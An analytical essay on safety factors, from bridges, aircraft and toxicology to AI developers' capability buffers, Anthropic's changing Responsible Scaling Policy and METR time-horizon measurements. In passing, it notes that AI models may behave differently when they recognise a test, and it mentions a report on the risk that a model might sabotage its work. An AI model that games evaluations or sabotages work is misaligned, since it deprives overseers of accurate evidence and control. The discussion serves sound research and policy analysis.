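# What quantity could serve as a safety factor for advanced AI systems

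## What a safety factor is and what it requires

A safety factor is the load at which a system fails divided by the load its designers expect it to bear. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 collapses under twice the heaviest traffic its engineers planned for, and the spare strength allows for errors in their estimates. Structural engineers have used safety factors since the nineteenth century, and toxicologists and aircraft regulators use versions of the same idea. Developers and regulators of advanced AI have recently adopted it too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has used a sixfold buffer of computing power below its danger thresholds, and the European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers calls for a margin on estimated risk. Whether these margins can protect an AI system as a safety factor protects a bridge depends on what they measure and on conditions that bridge builders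 rarely state because steel meets them.

### Definitions and typical values

Two different numbers go by the name. The realized factor describes a particular structure:

realized safety factor = failure load ÷ expected load

The required factor, also called the design factor, is the minimum that a law, code or contract sets. A design passes if its realized factor is at least that large.

A safety margin expresses the reserve as a distance. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, gives the example of air traffic control, which keeps planes a minimum distance apart; the margin there is a number of meters, and nobody divides anything. Structural engineers also use a relative margin:

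relative margin = (realized factor ÷ required factor) − 1

Under this convention, a part with a margin of zero just meets its requirement, and a part with a required factor of 3 and a margin of 1 has a realized factor of 6. Some textbooks leave out the required factor and subtract 1 from the realized factor, so a quoted margin is hard to interpret without knowing which convention was used.

Buildings commonly have a factor of about 2 for each structural member. That is fairly low, because engineers understand the loads well and neighboring members can usually take over when one fails. Cars have a factor of about 3, and pressure vessels 3.5 to 4. Parts whose failure could kill someone may have 4 or more, often 10. Transport aircraft have a factor of only 1.5.

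Aircraft use a low safety factor because of weight, since an aircraft with a factor of 5 throughout would probably never leave the ground. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Strength and deformation* (2010), US manufacturers multiply the limit load, which is the largest load they expect in service, by 1.5, and the structure must hold the result for at least three seconds without failing. This small margin is acceptable only because other measures add to it. Acar, Kale and Haftka, in *Effects of Error, Variability, Testing and Safety Factors on Aircraft Safety*, calculated that a factor of 1.5 alone corresponds to a failure probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Conservative assumptions about materials, together with certification tests, bring the calculated figure down to about 1 in 10 million. *Structural Safety Measures for Airplanes* (Acar, Kale and colleagues, 2006) puts the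 actual rate lower still, at about 1 in 100 million per flight segment. The calculated and actual figures don't measure quite the same thing, but on either one the safety factor accounts for only two or three of the seven or eight powers of ten by which the failure probability is reduced. Testing, redundancy and careful material data account for the rest.

The factor of 1.5 was a compromise of opinion based on flying experience, and no one derived it from theory either. *Factor of Safety* (Muller and Schmid, 1978), a history of US Air Force practice, begins earlier, with Wilbur Wright, who wrote to his father in 1900 that his machine would sustain "about five times my weight". In the 1920s designers had assumed a factor of about 2, but flight tests showed that the real factor could be much lower. In 1924 James Doolittle pulled a fighter plane up sharply at 162.5 miles per hour and recorded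 a load of 7.8 times the force of gravity. The plane was built to withstand 8.5, so the real factor for that maneuver was about 1.1.

### What the factor covers

Doolittle put a higher load on the plane than its designers had foreseen. Hansson lists four other things a safety factor has to allow for: material that is worse than expected, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error in design or calculation.

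Statistics can describe the variation in loads and materials, at least near the middle of the range. But structures fail at the extremes, when an unusually heavy load meets an unusually weak beam, and data on those cases are scarce. Test results for a material often fit two standard probability curves equally well, yet the curves can differ enormously about the weakest samples. For imperfect theories, unknown mechanisms and plain mistakes, engineers have no distribution at all. Hansson points out that it is hard to see how engineers could adjust a calculation for the chance that the calculation itself is wrong. A safety factor of 2 covers some of that chance without requiring anyone to estimate it.

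A safety factor usually guards against only one way of failing. An engineer may need one factor against permanent bending and another against fatigue, in which repeated loads far below the breaking point eventually crack the metal. A single safety factor for a whole bridge is therefore shorthand, and a large factor against one kind of failure doesn't protect against another.

### A worked example

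The safety factor alone does not determine the chance of failure. Suppose a component's strength averages 200 units of force and the load on it averages 100, so the safety factor is 2. Suppose also that strength and load are independent and normally distributed. The component fails when the load exceeds the strength, meaning that M = strength − load is negative.

M also follows a bell curve. Its mean is 200 − 100 = 100. Its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is the square root of the sum of the squares of the two separate standard deviations. Elishakoff (2001), in *Interrelation Between Safety Factors and Reliability*, a report for NASA, works through this case, and the result comes to

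P(failure) = Φ( −(μ_S − μ_L) ÷ √(σ_S² + σ_L²) )

where μ_S and μ_L are the mean strength and mean load, σ_S and σ_L their standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

With standard deviations of 20 each, M has a standard deviation of √(400 + 400), or about 28.3. Zero is then 3.54 standard deviations below the mean, and the component fails with a probability of about 0.0002. With standard deviations of 60 each, M has a standard deviation of about 84.9, zero is only 1.18 standard deviations below the mean, and the probability of failure is about 0.12. The second component fails nearly 600 times as often, although both have a safety factor of 2.

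| Mean strength | Mean load | Standard deviation of each | Safety factor | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 20 | 2 | 0.0002 |
| 200 | 100 | 60 | 2 | 0.12 |
| 400 | 100 | 60 | 4 | 0.0002 |

Doubling the mean strength, as in the last row, restores the original reliability only if the stronger component varies no more in absolute terms than the weaker one did. Often the scatter grows with the strength. If it stays at 30 percent of the mean, Elishakoff's algebra shows that the failure probability never falls below about 0.0004, however large the factor. Reducing it further requires making the strength more predictable. A sixfold or tenfold buffer on some property of an AI system has the same problem, because its usefulness depends on how far off the estimates at either end could be.

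### Factors or probabilities

Results like these have led some engineers to want to abandon the safety factor. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues that the true factor is a statistical distribution, because strength and load both vary, and that no single value of it has engineering significance. It argues for using the probability of failure instead. Elishakoff collects harsher criticisms, including Freudenthal's complaint that engineers refine their stress calculations and then fall back on "dubious empirical numbers called safety factors".

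Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, concluded that engineers need both probabilistic design and safety factors. Probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely each failure is and how much harm it would do, works well for setting priorities and judging how much a safety measure helps. But in most applications, too much is uncertain for it to give an objective probability of failure, and they call safety factors indispensable for dangers that have no meaningful probability. Hansson had earlier imagined a ship that analysts calculate is almost certain never to sink, and whose lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they could be expected to save. He argued that a good engineer would fit the lifeboats anyway, because the analysis may be wrong.

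The two camps differ less in practice than in their papers. Elishakoff proposes choosing the factor so that it delivers a stated reliability, which would give the factor a rationale. Structural design rules already combine the two approaches. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* (Clausen and Cantwell, 2007) describes a method in which the designer typically takes a strength that only 5 percent of samples fall below and a load that only 5 percent of loads exceed, then applies a further factor to each. The statistics account for the variation that engineers have measured, and the factors are meant to cover the remaining uncertainty.

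AI is an extreme case in this dispute because nobody has a record of catastrophes from which to estimate how often an advanced AI system would cause one. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) called quantitative risk assessment for general-purpose AI "very nascent". Doorn and Hansson defend safety factors for this kind of situation. A safety factor can be set without a probability of failure, but it still requires other information, and toxicology illustrates how much.

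### Safe doses

Toxicologists cannot ethically look for the dose that poisons people. They look instead for a dose that causes no observed harm in animals, and divide it. In 1954 two toxicologists at the US Food and Drug Administration, Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, proposed dividing by 100, and the figure is still in wide use. Hansson, in the encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors*, explains how toxicologists now account for it: a factor of 10 for the difference between animals and humans, times a factor of 10 for the differences among humans. Clausen and Cantwell give a fuller version:

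reference dose = no-effect dose ÷ (U_A × U_H × U_S × U_D × M)

U_A covers the step from animals to humans, U_H covers unusually sensitive people, U_S covers the use of short studies to judge long exposure, U_D covers gaps in the data, and M covers any other concerns the experts have. Because each divisor stands for one named kind of uncertainty, the rule is easier to challenge than a single factor of 1.5. *Generalizing the safety factor approach* (Clausen, Hansson and Nilsson, 2006) found no sign that toxicologists and engineers had ever exchanged ideas about safety factors, although both fields have to separate natural variability from lack of knowledge and both depend on the extremes of their distributions.

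The rule can still suggest more certainty than the data support. In a hypothetical example from Clausen and Cantwell, rats tolerate 4 milligrams of a substance per kilogram of body weight. Dividing by 10 to estimate a safe dose for humans gives 0.4 milligrams per kilogram. But a statistical analysis of the same hypothetical studies puts the highest harmless human dose between about 0.15 and 33 milligrams per kilogram. A limit of 0.4 may therefore be far too strict or may allow harm, and the rule gives no way to tell which.

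### Five requirements

Engineers and toxicologists take much for granted when they calculate a safety factor by dividing one number by another. At least five conditions must hold for the ratio to serve as a safety factor.

1. Load and strength must come in one unit. A bridge's capacity and its traffic are both weights, and the harmless dose and the permitted dose are both milligrams per kilogram. For an AI system someone first has to say what the load is and what the strength is, and then find a single quantity that measures both.

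2. The failure point must be known, at least roughly. This is harder than it sounds even for buildings: as *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* observes, most structures never collapse, so engineers generally do not know their real reserves of strength. They can, however, break samples of steel and load a test structure until it gives way. Toxicologists have animals. If nobody has found the failure point of the system itself or of a good stand-in, the top half of the fraction is a guess, and multiplying a guess by a safety factor does not improve it.

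3. Risk must be monotone in the quantity, meaning that it never falls as the quantity moves in the direction called dangerous. Clausen and Cantwell show that the toxicologists' rule depends on this assumption, and they note a disputed exception, hormesis, in which a low dose does more of a certain harm than a higher one. Where that happens, staying further below the limit can make things worse. For AI, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* goes only as far as saying that less capable models "often" pose less risk, which is weaker than monotone.

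4. Ratios or differences on the scale must mean something. Twice the weight is twice the weight anywhere on the scale, whereas 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is arbitrary. A ratio needs a true zero, and a difference needs steps of equal size. A scale that only ranks systems supports neither. Even on a good scale the benefit depends on how risk responds: Hansson points out that a tenfold cut in dose cuts the risk tenfold only if risk is proportional to dose, and at very low doses nobody knows whether it is.

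5. The party under measurement must not be able to distort the result easily. A beam in a test rig bends as it would in the bridge. A company that reports on its own product can choose what to count and when to measure, and an AI model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, so here AI departs furthest from steel.

A quantity can be weak on one of these requirements and still serve as a safety factor. Aircraft rules allow a low factor because tests and inspections compensate for it, and a poor scale matters less if the failure point is far away. An unknown failure point or a risk that is not monotone is harder to work around, because then nobody can tell whether there is any reserve.

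### First attempts to carry the idea over to AI

Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, made an early attempt at a direct translation. They group safety factors and margins together as "safety reserves", and they start from the fact that a machine-learning model may meet data unlike the data it learned from. Call the unknown difference θ. For each possible θ, one can compare the model's risk, meaning its average loss, with the risk of the best model anyone could have built knowing θ in advance. The reserve comes from training the model so that the worst such ratio, or the worst such difference, stays small:

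max over θ of R(h, θ) ÷ R*(θ)

Here R(h, θ) is the risk of model h, and R*(θ) is the risk of the best possible model. They propose a similar ratio for fairness, which limits the expected harm to a protected group to at most 5/4 of the harm to everyone else. This limit comes from the four-fifths rule in discrimination law.

This satisfies the first requirement because it divides one risk by another, and a ratio of risks is meaningful. But it has no failure point. It compares a model with the best available alternative, and a model twice as bad as the best may be harmless, while even the best may be too dangerous to use. The method also requires someone to list the possible values of θ, so it leaves out hazards that nobody has thought of, which are a large part of why engineers want a safety factor.

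*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) designs a safety layer for a hypothetical agent with artificial general intelligence and proves properties of it on paper. To address how closely a real machine would match the proof, Holtman uses the example of a bridge, which also shows where the number in a safety factor comes from. The bridge's designer simulates it under many plausible conditions and requires the force on every steel beam to stay below the strength of the steel divided by 3. The 3 covers several uncertainties. Variation between beams is easy to quantify because steel mills publish good figures on it. Extreme weather and future traffic are harder to quantify, and feedback loops, in which wind sets the deck swinging and the traffic reacts to the swing, are the hardest. Holtman expects a learning algorithm that interacts with people to contain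 feedback loops less tractable than any in a bridge.

No formula derives a safety factor of 3 from these uncertainties. Holtman explains that engineers work within a "safety culture", a body of written and unwritten rules about which numbers are good enough. A profession revises these rules over time, sometimes after a disaster. The agent in the paper also needs such numbers, for example a 5-meter empty zone around its computer with intrusion alarms, and Holtman says that choosing them poses the same problem as choosing the 3. Bridge builders inherited their rules, but AI developers have had only a few years to form theirs, and they can't reasonably wait to learn from disasters as other industries did.

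Later proposals draw on the way developers build AI models and use the following terms. A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict text from a very large collection, and then through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results on tasks. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in training. Because algorithms improve, the same number of operations yields a more able model each year. Effective compute adjusts the count for this improvement so that models trained with different methods can be compared. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, at which a developer says stronger safeguards become necessary.

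*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) applies the engineering term to advanced AI models. The catalog, written for the people drafting standards under the EU's AI Act, includes a "margin of safety" between the current model and a plausible version of it that would be dangerous. Developers would track this margin using component tasks, which are parts of the dangerous activity, or proxy tasks, which resemble it. The paper compares this margin to the one for critical fasteners, for which engineers use a factor of 4 or more. Where a large margin is impractical, it suggests more inspection, as in the aircraft industry.

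This comes closest of the early attempts to a real safety factor, because it names a failure point and puts the current model and the dangerous one on the same scale. However, the failure point is hypothetical. A fastener maker has snapped thousands of bolts, whereas AI developers have to imagine both the dangerous model and its score on the proxy tasks. Engineers in a mature field can also often look up the acceptable threshold in an approved standard. Gipiškis and colleagues see no such shortcut for general-purpose AI, because choosing the threshold takes moral as well as technical judgment and should not be left to the developer alone.

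## Anthropic's buffer below its capability thresholds

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a margin that closely resembles a safety factor. Version 1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2023) committed the company to testing its models for dangerous abilities at set intervals during training. The company aimed to design the tests so that a model would trigger them at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. Thirteen months later it dropped the number because it could not confidently predict such a gap, and the July 2026 version of the policy still does not specify one.

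### How the sixfold buffer worked

The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level paired a set of abilities with the safeguards Anthropic thought they required. Claude 2, its model at the time, was at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic committed to pause training before a model's abilities outstripped its safeguards.

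That promise is hard to keep because developers train models in discrete sizes, thorough tests take a long time, and a model in training keeps improving during testing. A company that tested only for the dangerous ability itself might find it well after the model had acquired it. Anthropic therefore planned to test every time effective compute grew fourfold, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It also aimed to make the tests less demanding than the dangerous ability, so that a model would trigger them with about a sixth of the effective compute needed to reach ASL-3. Because this sixfold buffer was larger than the fourfold testing interval, training could continue during the tests.

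Suppose that danger begins at 600 units of effective compute. A sixfold buffer puts the warning line at 100. In the worst case, a model at 99 units narrowly passes the tests, and the next round is not due until 396 units, where the testers discover the problem. By then, Anthropic could count on a factor of only about 1.5 (600 divided by 396), the same as for transport aircraft.

Anthropic planned to track effective compute through measures such as how well a model predicts unseen text, but it defined the warning line as a test score. For self-replication, the test used tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours, such as fine-tuning an open-source model to insert a hidden trigger. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, since developers could probably raise a 10 percent success rate much higher with little effort. It reached the warning line if it passed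 at least half of the tasks. Anthropic called this a conservative line that implemented the buffer, but it gave no calculation connecting half of the tasks to a sixfold gap in compute.

Anthropic's sixfold buffer was also a kind of maximum, whereas a required safety factor is only a minimum. If a model triggered the tests, but further analysis showed that the buffer was larger than sixfold and the model was not close to ASL-3, the company would treat the tests as faulty, write new ones, and resume training.

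### How long the buffer would last

The company's estimate of how fast effective compute grows appears in a later document, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, from which the sixfold buffer had already disappeared. Anthropic put the average for 2018 to 2024 at about 35-fold a year. It multiplied three figures: 4.2 for growth in training compute, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for improvements made after pretraining. If growth is steady, the time needed to use up a buffer is

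time in years = ln(buffer) ÷ ln(growth per year)

For a sixfold buffer this is 1.79 ÷ 3.56, or about half a year.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Sixfold buffer | Fourfold testing interval | Remaining factor of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-fold (without gains after pretraining) | 8.7 months | 6.7 months | 2.0 months |
| 35-fold (Anthropic's estimate) | 6.0 months | 4.7 months | 1.4 months |
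| 1,225-fold (twice the rate of progress) | 3.0 months | 2.3 months | 0.7 months |

The factor of 3 is the weakest of the three figures, since Anthropic calls it an informal estimate. Without it, growth falls to about 12-fold a year and the buffer lasts almost nine months. Doubling the rate of progress would mean 35-fold growth twice in one year, which would halve every duration. That case is now plausible. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, put recent progress on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. METR did not measure effective compute, but a fixed buffer would run out sooner on any scale on which models improve faster.

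Six months may be long enough. Anthropic had promised to stop at the warning line if its safeguards were not ready, so the buffer had to cover only the time until the testers noticed that a model had crossed that line. The last column of the table is more relevant here. At 35-fold growth, the testers would have about six weeks to finish their work before a model became dangerous in the worst case, and at twice that rate of progress they would have three weeks.

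### From sixfold to "sufficiently far"

Version 2.0, which took effect in October 2024, removed the buffer. Anthropic explained in the changelog that specific methods go out of date as research advances. It also wrote that the science of evaluations was too immature to predict "the precise buffer we should require between current models and a Capability Threshold", though it still described making that prediction as a goal.

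In versions 2.0 to 2.2, Anthropic replaced the number with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" below each capability threshold. The case had to cover the most likely routes to harm, tests showing that the model lacked the necessary skills, evidence that a realistic attacker could not draw those skills out, and an informal forecast of how much the results would improve before the next round of testing. If the company could not make the case, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

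This was stricter than the sixfold buffer in one respect, because version 2.0 presumed a model dangerous until Anthropic had shown otherwise, while version 1.0 had presumed it safe until a test indicated otherwise. But nobody outside the company could check whether a model was "sufficiently far" away, because the phrase has no unit. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, made the final decision.

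Anthropic kept the fourfold testing interval but extended the time-based interval from three months to six, because the shorter one had pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing well. At 35-fold annual growth, six months of progress multiplies effective compute by 5.9, which would use up nearly all of the old buffer. That schedule is hard to reconcile with a sixfold margin. As partial compensation, the officer could limit further training to less than a fourfold increase when a model was just below a threshold. Anthropic also included some unquantified headroom for the chance that someone would steal a model or fine-tune it in the months after testing, while admitting that such effects were very hard to estimate. Versions 2.1 and 2.2, both from the first half of 2025, changed the list of thresholds and the security rules but kept this arrangement.

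Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was completely rewritten for version 3.0, of February 2026, and presents the change as a response to a collective action problem. Earlier versions had committed the company to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It therefore separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry, and declined to commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

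Anthropic then made four small revisions by July. The last, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, keeps capability thresholds and the protections already in place for current models. It contains no numerical buffer, no fourfold testing trigger and no requirement to stay "sufficiently far" below a threshold. If a model crosses a threshold, the policy calls for a strong argument that catastrophe remains unlikely, which is close to a safety case. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It promises to delay development only in certain situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match one of its highly capable models.

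In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, judged that honesty about constraints was better than commitments a company would not follow in practice, but it worried that other developers would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The current policy gives outsiders more to read but removes a margin of safety they could check. Under the earlier policy, they could at least have asked Anthropic to show that a warning test sat sixfold below the dangerous level of capability.

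### The buffer in use

Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2024) described tests on any frontier model with four times the compute of the last one tested, and new tests of the best model every three months. Anthropic followed this schedule fairly closely. When it reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late.

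In at least one domain, Anthropic intended to keep a sixfold buffer but never established it. The web page that records changes to the policy still includes the review's admission that the tests in that domain "were not explicitly designed to establish the 6x scaling buffer" (Anthropic, 2026). The company had relied on observation and rough estimates because its techniques could not give confident predictions. It saw minimal risk in this as long as abilities improved smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

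Readers outside the company had trouble working out where the warning line was, and a limit this ambiguous is hard to enforce. Under Version 1.0's definition of ASL-3, a model that passes half of the self-replication tasks is ASL-3, but in the appendix the same score is a warning that implements the buffer below ASL-3. Either there is no buffer or ASL-3 has no score of its own. By May 2024 Anthropic was using the terms "red line" and "yellow line", and a commenter on the forum thread *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy* had to guess that yellow was meant to be at least sixfold below red. Another reader accused the company of ignoring what the policy required if a model reached the line, then withdrew the charge that October after concluding that the text was ambiguous.

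The most important decision came under the later wording, in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but unlike with earlier models, it could not clearly rule this out. The system card released with the model describes the safety tests behind the decision (Anthropic, 2025). Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, stayed at ASL-2.

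This kind of margin widens as the evidence gets weaker. Poor tests leave more doubt, so a company that follows the rule adds safeguards earlier, whereas a sixfold ratio stays the same however unreliable the tests are. Anthropic anticipated that it might spend a substantial period adding safeguards for models that were not demonstrably close to the threshold. The weakness is that the company itself decides when it has ruled out a capability.

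A later case shows how much depends on that judgment. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". This time Anthropic did not respond to the doubt by treating the model as having crossed the threshold. It instead published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, which covered much of what crossing the threshold would have required.

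The threshold for AI-accelerated research has since raised the same difficulty. Under version 3.4, it applies when the company either observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress, and including expected doublings gives some advance warning. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reported that Anthropic announced on November 10, 2026 that it had met the threshold based on its expectations, although it assessed that its newest model had not. Five days earlier, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found it plausible that the company's July models had already passed its early warning threshold, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, likewise concluded from the evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.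 A warning threshold gives less warning than its position suggests if well-informed people can disagree for months about whether a model has passed it.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, resembled Anthropic's original scheme. DeepMind aimed to test its models every time effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Its early-warning tests were supposed to leave an adequate buffer below each "critical capability level", its name for a capability threshold, but it didn't specify the buffer's size.

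In the 2025 versions of its framework, DeepMind used the term "alert threshold" for a test result indicating that a model might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. The margin must therefore be at least as large as the progress a model could make between rounds. Unlike a fixed sixfold ratio, such a margin should widen when progress speeds up, but only if someone forecasts the progress correctly. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, but DeepMind judged that it had not reached the critical level.

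OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main capability thresholds. A model is at "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and at "Critical" if it could open up unprecedented ones. In the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI planned to run tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. In the April 2025 version, it relied on "indicative thresholds", which are test scores suggesting that a model may have reached High or Critical and needs closer study. It didn't specify the distance between an indicative score and the actual threshold in compute, time or any other unit. Like Anthropic, OpenAI has allowed for uncertainty in practice. In July 2025 it treated its ChatGPT agent as High for biological and chemical risks without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

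*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) compares the policies of twelve companies. The shared elements it lists include capability thresholds and rules about when to test, but not a numerical safety margin.

### The case for a buffer

Without a buffer, a developer that tests at intervals will sooner or later overshoot a capability threshold, by an amount that depends on luck. A buffer also protects against tests that miss part of what a model can do. Under version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic expected that, because of the buffer, it would usually not have to withdraw a model if it discovered after release that testers had underestimated it. A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a forum post about version 2.0, quoted that clause and thought the new policy slightly worse on this point.

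Anthropic also reported that it had tried to specify in advance which test results would indicate an intolerable risk, because clear commitments make it harder to relax standards under pressure to release a product. It conceded that this might produce "somewhat crude or arbitrary thresholds". Bridge builders accept the same tradeoff, because a crude number that people follow can protect better than a refined one that they renegotiate each time.

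A bolt maker can break bolts to measure their strength, but Anthropic had no dangerous model to test. In version 1.0, it noted that the highest biosafety levels cover germs that already exist, while the higher ASLs describe systems that nobody has built, and that it was unclear how much further scaling would make a model like Claude 2 dangerous. To place a warning test sixfold below danger, Anthropic would need to know how a model with one-sixth of the dangerous compute would score on it. That requires either a dangerous model to scale down from or a reliable law connecting compute to the dangerous ability, and the company had neither.

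The effect of this ignorance can be estimated. Suppose that Anthropic's best guess put danger at exactly six times the warning line, and that the logarithm of the true failure point follows a bell curve around the logarithm of that guess. The chance that a model is already dangerous when it is a factor r below the guessed failure point is then

P(already dangerous) = Φ( −ln r ÷ ln k )

where k is the typical error of the guess, meaning that the truth lies within a factor of k in either direction about two times in three. The values of k below are illustrative.

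| Typical error of the guess | Already dangerous at the warning line (r = 6) | Already dangerous at the next test in the worst case (r = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 0.5% | 28% |
| Factor of 3 | 5% | 36% |
| Factor of 10 | 22% | 43% |

At 35-fold growth a year, a forecaster who misjudges the arrival of a dangerous ability by just under eight months is off by a factor of 10, and one who misjudges it by just under four months is off by a factor of 3. Few forecasters of AI progress would claim to be that precise, so on these assumptions the sixfold buffer was at best about as wide as the uncertainty it was supposed to cover.

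The calculation also assumes that dangerous abilities develop gradually, so that an easier test gives warning of a harder ability. Anthropic hoped for smooth scaling laws that would make dangerous abilities predictable, but observed in the same document that each new generation of models had emergent abilities, which made future models unusually hard to anticipate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) still lists the possibility that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" as a limitation of its assessment of misaligned models. If an ability appears all at once between one-sixth of the dangerous compute and the full amount, the warning test may detect nothing.

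The load is also uncertain, because Anthropic found no clear distinction between trying extremely hard to draw a dangerous ability out of a model and training the model to have it. Version 1.0 dealt with this by counting whatever a model could do after additional training that cost less than 1 percent of the original training. Version 2.0 dropped that figure along with the sixfold buffer. A model's distance from danger therefore depends partly on how much effort an attacker is assumed to make.

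Anthropic has also moved the failure points. In October 2024 it decided that the self-replication abilities it had chosen as an ASL-3 trigger did not require ASL-3 safeguards, and made them a checkpoint for further study instead. In May 2026 it redefined its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to match the threat more closely. Both changes may well be improvements. But after the first change, a sixfold buffer below the 2023 self-replication trigger would have been measured from a level that Anthropic no longer considered dangerous enough to need ASL-3.

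One response is to measure the gap between levels in units of harm. *Responsible Scaling*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes this. A company would set its ASL-4 threshold at a maximum yearly risk before safeguards, such as 1 in 10,000, and its ASL-3 threshold a hundred times lower. This would give the gap a clear meaning, since a hundredfold difference in probability is the same anywhere on the scale. It would not locate the failure point, however, because the company would still have to work out the probability for each model.

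The fourfold testing interval does not have this problem, because a developer can estimate the effective compute of the last model it tested and of the one in training without knowing where danger begins. That may be why the interval outlasted the sixfold buffer by more than a year. It limits how much a model can change between tests, but it does not measure how close the model is to becoming dangerous.

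## Test scores as a measure of distance from danger

A developer that cannot predict dangerous abilities from compute can measure ability directly. It tests the model on a set of tasks, decides which score would signal danger, and keeps the model's score below that. The gap between the two scores is the evaluation headroom. The term also refers to the gap between the model's score and the highest score the test allows. This gap matters because, when a model solves nearly every task, the developer can't tell from the score whether the model is slightly better than the tasks require or far better.

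Percentage scores are a poor unit of distance because nobody can say how much ability ten more percentage points represent. METR's time horizon, the best-known attempt at a better unit, expresses ability as an amount of human working time, a scale with a true zero and meaningful ratios.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take human experts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning. The easiest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a tool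 for testing trading strategies run thirty times as fast.

METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt the tasks against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. The model then attempts each task several times, a program scores the results, and METR fits a curve to them:

P(success) = σ( β × (ln h − ln t) )

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's horizon, and β describes how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the probability of success is one half. The calculation doesn't include how long the model itself works on the task.

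By this measure, GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3 (2025) had a horizon of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled about every seven months.

### An interval wider than the margin

METR posts new results in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In May 2026 it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours and a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. At the same time, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

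Few of the tasks were still too hard for the model. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. METR (2026) had enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January but acknowledged then that relatively few of them were beyond the latest models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, described the same problem with Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated time horizon was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR also has to guess the human time more often for the longest tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 29 percent of the task lengths across the whole set were expert estimates, used because valid measurements were missing.

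Suppose a regulator decided a model becomes dangerous at a horizon of 40 hours, a working week, and required a safety factor of 2. Mythos Preview, with an estimated horizon of 16 hours, would pass with a factor of 2.5. At the low end of the interval the factor would be 4.7, and at the high end it would be 0.7, meaning the model would already be past the 40-hour threshold. The interval spans a factor of 6.5, which is too wide to establish whether the model has a twofold margin.

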